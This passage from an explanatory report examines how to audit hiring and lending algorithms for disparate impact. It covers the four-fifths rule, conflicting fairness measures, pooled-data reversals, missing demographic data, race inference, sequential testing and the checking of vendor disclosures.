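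The guidelines may not last, because in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that they are unconstitutional. It argued that they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race. On its reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and employers can be liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones with no plausible link to the job. An employer could then defend a penalty for employment gaps by calling the gaps a rational sign of unreliability, without evidence that they predict anything. Supporters of the 2025 executive order share the worry about race-based decisions, and it has some force. But the opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court held that the absence of discriminatory intent did not make the company's requirements lawful.

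The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Still, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. The immediate effect on employers is uncertainty about whether to keep testing, the subject of Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

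### Why EU law has no four-fifths rule

The corresponding concept in EU law is indirect discrimination. It arises when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule or practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's equality directives set no numerical threshold for this disadvantage. They also cover a practice that *would* cause such a disadvantage, so a claimant can sometimes succeed without statistics.

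The *Seymour-Smith* case shows that a fixed threshold can miss a disparity that a court considers large enough to require justification. British employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the condition. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which is above the four-fifths threshold. In 1999 the European Court of Justice doubted that those figures alone showed a considerable difference. It added that a smaller disparity could count if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the national court. A majority of the House of Lords then found that the disparity was large enough, although it accepted the government's justification for the rule.

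European courts decide case by case which people to compare, over what period, and whether the aim justifies the harm. This suits the purpose of the law better than a fixed threshold, because a small gap in access to a basic right can matter more than a large gap in access to a minor benefit. It also makes the outcome much less predictable, so an auditor who reports a ratio of 0.85 cannot tell an applicant whether the gap is lawful.

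### When the measures conflict

An auditor usually cannot avoid the choice by requiring a tool to satisfy every measure at once, because few tools can. The best-known demonstration came from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, and that because the groups reoffended at different rates (51 per cent for Black defendants in the data and 39 per cent for white defendants), an equally reliable label was bound to have unequal error rates.

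Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Here *p* is the base rate, which in hiring is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified. If precision and the miss rate are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that never passes an unqualified person.

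An example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women illustrates the identity. Of the men, 50 per cent are qualified, and of the women, 30 per cent. A tool has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both groups. It passes 350 of the 500 qualified men. They make up 70 per cent of all the men it passes, so it passes 500 men in total, 150 of them unqualified. There are 500 unqualified men, so the false positive rate for men is 0.30. The tool passes 210 of the 300 qualified women. They make up 70 per cent of all the women it passes, so it passes 300 women in total, 90 of them unqualified. There are 700 unqualified women, so the false positive rate for women is 0.13.

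Tool A in the table is this tool. Tools B and C face the same applicants but equalise different things.

| | Men passed (qualified) | Women passed (qualified) | Precision, men / women | Miss rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A: equal precision and miss rate | 500 (350) | 300 (210) | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.60 |
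| Tool B: equal error rates | 450 (350) | 350 (210) | 0.78 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Tool C: equal selection rates and precision | 300 (210) | 300 (210) | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.13 | 1.00 |

Tool A fails the four-fifths rule badly, but its vendor can truthfully advertise that a pass is equally reliable for both sexes and that qualified women and men have the same chance of getting one. Tool C has a perfect impact ratio, but it rejects 58 per cent of the qualified men and 30 per cent of the qualified women. If the law leaves the choice of measure to the developer, as the AI Act does, the developer can pick one that its product satisfies.

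Which measure matters most depends on what a mistake does to the person. A false positive can put a defendant in jail, whereas in hiring it gives someone an interview. An applicant's main complaint is likely to be that the tool rejected her although she was qualified. The miss rate is therefore the natural measure in hiring, but employers can hardly ever calculate it. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, where a law may require proportional selection, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Title VII does not require equal proportions, since it lets an employer justify a disparity.

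The conflict also depends on how "qualified" is defined. If it means five years of unbroken service in the example, switching to a definition based on skills might raise the women's base rate from 30 to 45 per cent and remove most of the conflict. An auditor should therefore question the base rates, which the mathematics takes as given.

### Disparities that disappear when jobs are pooled

A vendor's tool usually screens applicants for many jobs, and an auditor who adds them together can get the wrong answer with perfectly accurate data. Consider two jobs:

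| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 308 of 1,000 (30.8%) | 1.18 |

In each job, the tool selects women at a lower rate than men, by a margin that fails the four-fifths rule. In the pooled figures, women have the higher rate, 30.8% against 26% for men. The men's ratio is therefore 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold, so every group passes. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because most women applied for job A, where the tool selects a larger share of applicants. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate in each job, it would have selected 440 women, 132 more than it did. Pooling can also create an apparent disparity when the tool selects men and women at equal rates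 within each job, if women apply mostly for the more competitive one.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found hidden disparities of this kind in real hiring records. The vendor pymetrics gave them data on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers are likely to reject the rest without human review.

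Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest ratio between groups, the Black rate divided by the white rate, is 0.90, and pymetrics had found nothing of concern in its own earlier pooled analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately. They counted an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

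On that basis, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6 per cent) had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 47 of 883 (5.3 per cent) had one on Asian applicants. These positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Grouping positions by occupation still hid nearly all of the adverse impact. The disparities arose even though the games contain no names or addresses and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds.

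This is strong evidence that pooled ratios can mislead, but it concerns only the first step of a disparate impact case. The researchers could not tell whether the games predict good work or whether a less discriminatory model was available. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers by the same team, describes the system as having "discriminated" against applicants, which the paper does not establish. The data come from a single vendor of game-based tests, so the rates may be quite different for tools that evaluate résumés. The recommendation that auditors calculate ratios for each position does not depend on those rates, because pooling works the same way for any tool.

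Opposite biases can cancel out within a single job too. A tool might penalise women for gaps in employment and favour them for a particular degree, leaving equal selection rates overall. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a test for this. It breaks each score down into the contributions of separate features, then trains a second model to predict the applicant's sex from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the tool is treating the groups differently. The test is strict, since a tool that rewards welding experience could fail it because more of the men can weld. The auditor would then still have to determine what the job requires.

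### Applicants rejected everywhere

Impact ratios compare groups at one employer or vendor, so they do not show whether the same individuals are rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because they could follow each applicant across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. As a rough comparison, if the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would receive none. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation, which is only about 20 people. The researchers calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the specific positions, and the observed rates exceeded it for every number of applications.

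This is partly because an applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days and feed into every pymetrics application in that time, and because some employers share the same model. The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people apply to only a handful of jobs. In a simulation in which people applied more widely within a realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected by every employer below 0.1 per cent. They would have needed only 10 if the decisions had been independent.

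Whether the algorithms cause the repeated rejections is less clear. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent from one employer to the next. But that experiment used résumés designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately. Without a measure of ability, the study cannot separate the effect of these differences from the effect of employers sharing a vendor.

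*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also objects that if each firm hires the top-ranked candidate still available, rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all, because stronger candidates leave the pool as they find work. That is true of rankings, but under a fixed cut-off such as pymetrics's, an applicant who scores 0.45 stays below the line however many others leave. The number of jobs still limits how many people are hired, whatever software employers use, so a shared vendor mainly affects who goes without work. It may concentrate long-term unemployment on people who belong to no protected group and so have no claim under discrimination law.

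### The case for simple measures

Despite these gaps, replacing the impact ratio with a more sophisticated measure would probably be a mistake. The ratio needs only two counts for each group, which an employer can easily take from its application log once it has recorded applicants' groups, and it doesn't require anyone to judge who was qualified. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on applicants' ability, which limited what they could conclude about repeated rejection but did not affect their finding of adverse impact. A regulator can likewise start an investigation from adverse impact without that information.

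Simple figures also let an outsider see which of two vendors is worse, or whether one vendor has become worse between two years, as long as the ratio is calculated the same way. If developers can choose between calibration, equal error rates and a causal model, they can present a different flattering result each time, and few readers could tell. Fixing the ratio by law prevents developers from choosing the measure that suits them.

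The main danger is that employers improve the ratio without improving their hiring, for instance by lowering a cut-off or by passing weaker women while overlooking stronger ones. Publishing the underlying counts would help, because readers could then work out the gap and the rejection rates. Separate figures for each job would also help, though the samples would be smaller and noisier. A law could also require employers with a ratio below 0.8 to produce evidence that their criteria are job-related, which is roughly how the 1978 guidelines were meant to work.

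## Missing group data, small samples and error in audit results

An impact ratio is easy to calculate only if the auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to. Employers and lenders often don't know, and even when they do, a group may be too small to support a conclusion. Both problems weaken the second premise, that the data represent the people affected.

### What organisations may ask

A résumé rarely states the applicant's race or disability. US employers usually ask about race and sex on a separate, optional form, and the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars questions about disability before a job offer. *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, a commentary by McCormack and Schwarz for the New York Civil Liberties Union, cites research suggesting that people hesitate to give such details when they don't know how the employer will use them. It also describes an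 audit that covered 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million others because the applicants' race was unknown.

For most loans, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the US consumer finance regulator's Regulation B, forbids lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The ban makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate, but it leaves the lender without the data to check whether its software discriminates. Mortgage lenders are an exception and must collect race, ethnicity and sex. Some small-business lenders will have to do so from 1 January 2028, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule* (2026). Any lender may also ask as part of a "self-test" of its own compliance, if it tells applicants why it wants the information and that answering is optional.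 Lenders now have less reason to run these tests, because the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, as amended in April 2026, rejects disparate-impact liability.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation puts ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation among its "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only under an exception. Sex and age are outside those categories, so companies can test for bias on them more easily. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed special-category data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The Commission had proposed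 to allow such processing where "necessary", but the Council and Parliament insisted on "strictly necessary", as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. A company that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
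- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Two of these conditions make auditing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could keep an outside auditor from seeing individual records, leaving only totals that the company has calculated. Early deletion means that nobody can recheck those totals. Article 4a also permits deployers to process sensitive data but does not require them to test for bias. An employer that has never asked applicants about their ethnicity has no such data to process, and applicants who are asked can decline to answer.

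### When applicants leave the question blank

Suppose 1,000 people apply through the résumé tool and 600 state their sex. The tool passes 120 of the 300 known men and 108 of the 300 known women, an impact ratio of 0.90. The other 400 applicants gave no answer, and the tool passed 140 of them. If the auditor could see that those 400 were 200 men, of whom 90 passed, and 200 women, of whom 50 passed, the overall ratio would drop to 0.75 and the tool would fail the four-fifths rule.

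| | Men passed | Women passed | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 120 of 300 (40%) | 108 of 300 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Applicants who did not | 90 of 200 (45%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.56 |
| Everyone | 210 of 500 (42%) | 158 of 500 (31.6%) | 0.75 |
| Lowest possible | 260 of 440 (59.1%) | 108 of 560 (19.3%) | 0.33 |
| Highest possible | 120 of 560 (21.4%) | 248 of 440 (56.4%) | 2.63 |

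The last two rows show the lowest and highest possible ratios. The lowest assumes that, among people whose sex is unknown, all 140 who passed were men and all 260 who failed were women. The highest assumes the opposite. The ratio for known applicants alone is right only if, within each sex, people who stated their sex passed at the same rate as people who did not, and the auditor cannot confirm that from the log.

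Bounds this wide rule out very little, but the auditor can work out what would have to be true for the tool's passing result to hold. If half of the 400 people who left the question blank were women, the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule only if between 56 and 96 of the 140 who passed were women. A follow-up survey of a random sample of the 400 could show whether that is plausible.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use a simpler formula, because published audits may give the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them the tool selected. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, its selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*). They divide each figure by the rate of the most selected group to get a range for the impact ratio, which for the women in the example is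 0.39 to 1.81. This is narrower than the range in the table because the formula holds the men's rate at 40 per cent, although men among the unknown applicants could change that rate too. Even with the narrower ranges this formula gives, 70 per cent of the impact ratios they checked in New York could have been below 0.8. A law could make tighter bounds possible, with almost no extra work, by requiring employers to publish how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected.

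### How much could be chance

Complete data can still mislead when it covers few people. If an employer's log includes every applicant in a year, its selection rates are exact for that year. But the auditor wants to know how the tool tends to treat women, and another year's applicants would have produced somewhat different rates.

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate. By convention, a result is significant if that probability, the p-value, is below 5 per cent. The four-fifths rule ignores sample size, so the two can disagree:

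| | 50 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 40% and 30% | 40% and 38% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 (fails) | 0.95 (passes) |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.44 to 1.29 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| p-value | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| Statistically significant? | No | Yes |

For the small employer, the standard error of the gap is √(0.35 × 0.65 × 2/50), or about 9.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is barely more than one standard error. For the large employer, the standard error is 0.7 points, so a 2-point gap is nearly three standard errors. With 50 people per group, a tool that treats both groups identically would fail the four-fifths rule about a third of the time. An auditor needs roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 40 and 30 per cent.

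An auditor should report both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, since US courts generally look for both. A significant gap can be too small to matter much, though here it still means 200 fewer women selected. When a company tests few people, even a large gap may not be significant, and the company can easily present that as a clean result.

One safeguard is to set a tolerance in advance and pass the tool only if the whole confidence interval for the gap between groups falls inside it. A small sample can then make the result "inconclusive". *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) applies this test to software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment. In one analysis by race, the gap in error rates was −3.91 percentage points, with an interval from −12.70 to 4.18, which is compatible with a serious disparity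 in one direction or a moderate one in the other. Anterior classed this result as weak evidence, while its comparisons by sex fell within the tolerance. Excluding records with missing details widened the intervals for race further.

Larger samples reduce only the error due to chance. In the audit with 10 million applications from people whose group was known, that error was negligible, but the 40 million applications with missing group data could have changed the ratio completely.

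### Small and overlapping groups

Samples shrink quickly when an auditor looks at race and sex together. If 6 per cent of 1,000 applicants are Asian and half of those are women, the audit has 30 Asian women. A tool that passes 40 per cent of such applicants in the long run could easily pass anywhere from 22 to 58 per cent of them in a given year, and each decision moves the rate by more than 3 points.

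Comparing every group with the one selected at the highest rate makes this worse, because that rate is often high partly by luck. If six groups of 50 people all have the same underlying pass rate of 40 per cent, the lowest observed rate will typically be only about 0.64 of the highest. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Leaving them out removes some noisy ratios, but also any evidence of how the tool treats those applicants.

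Audits may not reliably identify even the worst-off group. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits on US census survey data, excluding any group with fewer than 25 people. When the audits were rerun with complete group data but different random samples and settings, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed in 58 per cent of comparisons. Tomar recommends publishing each finding alongside how often it changes when the audit is rerun.

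Calculating separate figures for each job also makes each sample smaller. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard compromise between separate and pooled figures, compares men and women within each job and then combines the comparisons. This uses everyone's data and avoids the reversals that pooling can cause, but a bias against women in one job can still cancel out a bias against men in another.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

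An auditor who has no record of race can estimate it. The most common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(address | race) × P(race)

Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live on her block. The method multiplies the even odds from her surname by four, which gives an 80 per cent probability that she is Black. It assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

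Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, checked a version that also uses first names against the race that 38 million voters in six southern states had reported. It classified these shares correctly:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Marriage explains much of the gap in accuracy between men and women. The method correctly classified only 10.9 per cent of Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. Using their earlier surnames, it correctly classified 50.6 per cent. Accuracy also varies with income and age. *STRATA* (2025) gives BISG's overall error rate on Florida voters as 15.1 per cent and notes that it often labels minority residents of affluent areas as white.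 *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which considers the method for LinkedIn's members, cites reports that it works less well for younger people. It would therefore be less reliable in an audit of graduate recruitment, where many applicants are young.

Errors of this kind do not average out. Imagine 2,000 applicants, all either Black or white. Half each have an 80 per cent probability of being Black, and the other half each have a 20 per cent probability. The probabilities are exactly right, so the first group contains 800 Black applicants and the second contains 200. The tool passes 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60. It passes 340 people in the first group (240 Black, 100 white) and 460 in the second (60 Black, 400 white).

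The auditor sees only those totals. Weighting each person by the probabilities gives a Black pass rate of (0.8 × 340 + 0.2 × 460) ÷ 1,000, or 36.4 per cent, and a white pass rate of 43.6 per cent. The estimated ratio is 0.83, so a tool with a severe disparity passes the four-fifths rule. Labelling everyone in the first group Black and everyone in the second white gives pass rates of 34 and 46 per cent and a ratio of 0.74, which still understates the disparity.

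McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the general formula for the weighted estimate with two groups:

error in a group's estimated rate = −(average covariance between selection and group membership among people with the same name and address) ÷ (group's share of all applicants)

In the example, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.032. Dividing by the Black share of 0.5 and reversing the sign gives an overestimate of 6.4 points. The method understates a disparity whenever the tool disadvantages Black applicants relative to white applicants with the same name and address. In North Carolina's voter file, the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 points, and the weighted estimate was 24.1 points.

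McCartan and colleagues' correction, called BIRDiE, raised that estimate to 48.5. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. This assumption would fail for a hiring tool whose output depends on names. Dasanaike found that it also fails for women who take the surname of a husband of another race, because their politics differ from those of other women of their own race. Among Asian voters, the corrected method nearly doubled the estimated gap between men and women in party support.

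Inferring race can also make disparities look larger than they are. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites two mortgage studies where this happened, and shows that the distortion can persist even when the method classifies most people correctly. A likely reason is that when the method classifies richer Black borrowers as white, the borrowers it identifies as Black are poorer on average than Black borrowers as a whole.

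New York City prohibits inferred demographic data in its bias audits. This is sensible for a test that a tool can pass, since inference may well make the tool look fairer than it is. Inferred data is more useful to a regulator deciding which of a hundred lenders to investigate, because a large estimated disparity is reason enough to request better data.

### What test data can replace

If an employer has too few records of its own, New York lets the auditor use other employers' records or "test data", such as invented applications. The city has set no requirements for test data, except that the published summary must explain where the data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used applicant scores from a random number generator, so its results had nothing to do with the tool.

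Good test data can show how a tool responds to a particular change, such as a different first name, before any real person applies. But they can show selection rates among real applicants only if they reproduce the differences between the groups. For example, a tool might pass 50 per cent of people with continuous employment and 10 per cent of those with a long gap. If a quarter of the invented applicants of each sex have a long gap, the tool passes 40 per cent of both sexes, and the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 1.00. If 40 per cent of the real female applicants and 10 per cent of the real male applicants have such a gap, the tool passes 34 per cent of the women and 46 per cent of the men, and the ratio is 0.74.

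Building realistic test data requires knowing how résumés differ between groups, which usually means having real records with group labels. This complicates the EU's condition that companies use special-category data only when synthetic data would not work, because a developer may need the special-category data to show that its synthetic data are adequate.

### Checking results as they arrive

An annual audit can leave a biased tool in use for months, so an auditor might prefer to check the figures continuously. Repeating an ordinary significance test is a mistake, because each repeat raises the risk of a false positive. An auditor who tests the growing data ten times at the 5 per cent level has almost a one in five chance of wrongly finding bias in a fair tool at least once.

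A sequential test avoids this by using a stopping rule that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. One simple version takes applicants in pairs, a man and a woman, and ignores pairs in which the tool passes both or neither. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 when only the man passes or by 0.8 when only the woman does. If the tool passes men and women at the same rate, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and flag the tool if the score reaches 20. If the tool actually passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, this takes about 280 pairs on average, including the ignored ones.

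In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested a more elaborate method on models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They counted a gap between men and women of more than 5 percentage points as a violation and limited each run to 4,000 queries. For a model with a 17-point gap in selection rates, the test found the violation after 191 queries on average. A 9-point gap took 2,349, and a quarter of the runs ended without a conclusion. When they compared only people who actually earned over $50,000, the test missed a 7.5-point gap in 80 per cent of runs, although a fixed sample of 3,362 people always revealed it.

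Their stopping thresholds have no exact guarantee against false alarms, unlike the pairs test. One model within the tolerance failed in 2 of 20 runs, but 20 runs are too few to establish its real false alarm rate. A law that adopted sequential testing would need to specify the error guarantee and what happens to a tool when the result is inconclusive, since tools close to the legal limit will often get inconclusive results.

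## What can be checked about notices, documentation and explanations

The word "transparency" covers at least four things. A *notice* lets people know that software will evaluate them. *Documentation* describes a system as a whole, including its purpose, training data and test results. A *public register* lists systems where anyone can look them up. An *individual explanation* gives one person the reasons for one decision. An employer may do well on one and badly on another, so if an auditor reports only that a résumé tool is "transparent", readers can't tell which of these the employer does well.

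Inferring fair treatment from a passed audit rests on a third premise, that the disclosures are true and complete. For each kind of disclosure, an auditor can try to establish whether it exists, whether it is complete, whether it is true, and whether its reader can act on it. Each question is harder to answer than the one before. The table lists evidence that would help to answer them.

| | Does it exist? | Is it complete? | Is it true? | Can its reader act on it? |
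|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Visit the application page as an applicant would | Compare the text with what the law requires | Compare it with software contracts and logs | Find out whether applicants see it in time and have any choice |
| Documentation | Request the file | Check each required topic for specific content | Rerun the reported tests on the same data | See whether a buyer could decide from it if the product is suitable |
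| Public register | Search for the system | Compare the list with purchasing records | Compare each entry with the system itself | See whether people can find the system that judged them, and whom to contact |
| Individual explanation | Look for the letters sent to a sample of rejected applicants | Compare the stated reasons with all the data the system used | Change the stated facts and resubmit the case | See whether the person could correct, dispute or change something |

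The checks in the first two columns mostly involve reading and comparing documents. Those in the third usually require access to the system or the records behind it. Without that access, an auditor can confirm only that the employer has made the required statements.

### Notices

A notice contains so few claims that an auditor can check nearly all of them. With the résumé tool, the auditor can start an application, save a dated copy of the page, and compare it with the wording the law requires. A missing notice is harder to interpret because the employer may have broken the law or may not use such a tool, and the auditor needs the employer's software contracts or logs to find out which. This has been a problem in New York City.

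*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes disclosing that an organisation uses AI from disclosing how. A notice may disclose only that the organisation uses AI. Even a true and complete notice is of little use to an applicant who needs the job and whose only alternative is not to apply.

### What vendors write about their own systems

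Documentation contains many more claims than a notice, and buyers often have little other information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies write when American public agencies ask them to describe their AI products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, publishes a form for this purpose, the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers separately scored the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), then resolved their differences by discussion.

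Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they were. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a metric. Vendors that gave figures often didn't describe the data behind them, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None reported a test on a publicly available dataset.

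Vague statements are hard to disprove. To check the 90 per cent figure, an auditor would need the test questions, the answers the vendor counted as correct, and the version of the product it tested. The vendor of the image model could prove its claim by counting files, but a buyer would still not know whether the images resembled the ones its own staff would use. An auditor therefore has to insist on specific claims before checking whether they are true.

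The interviews suggest why the forms are so thin. Vendors saw the forms partly as advertising. They also worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests. Vendors that had built on another company's model often didn't know what data had trained it. More detailed questions would not solve that last problem, because a vendor cannot disclose what its supplier has withheld.

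The study measured how informative the forms were but did not check their accuracy, and vendors filled them in voluntarily. Vendors might write more in a confidential file that a regulator can demand, such as the technical file under the EU AI Act, although they would still want to make a good impression. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation. For example, if a vendor writes that people review every output for bias, the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system.

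### Public registers

The GovAI Coalition also keeps a searchable register of completed FactSheets. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition mainly checks whether the forms are complete and leaves each agency to judge their accuracy. Vendors value the register as a place to find customers, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. This helps explain why the entries describe benefits in more detail than faults.

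Someone searching a register cannot tell what it leaves out. If a city uses 40 AI systems and lists 25, every entry may be accurate, but a tenant won't find the tool that screened her housing application if it is one of the other 15. An auditor could find it by comparing the register with the city's purchasing records, though those may not show AI features that a supplier has added to software the city already had.

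What outsiders can verify from a register also depends on what its entries contain. Canada's published impact assessments give them much more to check than the EU's database of high-risk systems does. The largest online platforms in the EU must keep a searchable public archive of the advertisements they show.

### Two ways to explain a decision

Consider a lender that approves a loan only when the applicant's income minus her debt is at least 20,000. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 12,000 has a margin of 18,000, so the lender rejects her.

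A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The lender can truthfully tell this applicant to earn 2,000 more, to owe 2,000 less, or to combine the two in any way that adds up to 2,000.

A *feature attribution* divides responsibility for the decision among the facts that went into it. Two methods are especially common. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the applicant, records how the system scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. Here the formula gives income a weight of +1 and debt a weight of −1, so the two matter equally. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group and calculates how much each of her own figures moves the score away from the group's average. For a rule as simple as this one, the calculation is:

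contribution = weight × (applicant's figure − reference group's average)

The result depends on the reference group, as these invented averages show:

| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Contribution of her income | Contribution of her debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 | −2,000 |
| Approved applicants in her town | 31,000 | 5,000 | −1,000 | −7,000 |

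The lender would tell her that her income was too low if it used the first group and that her debt was too high if it used the second, and both calculations would be correct.

None of these explanations reveals whether the lender treats groups differently. Another lender might require a margin of 20,000 from women and 15,000 from men. It could truthfully give a woman with the same figures the same advice, to earn 2,000 more, even though a man with her income and debt would get the loan. "You would have been approved if you were a man" is an equally valid counterfactual, but the lender is unlikely to choose it.

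### When explanation methods disagree

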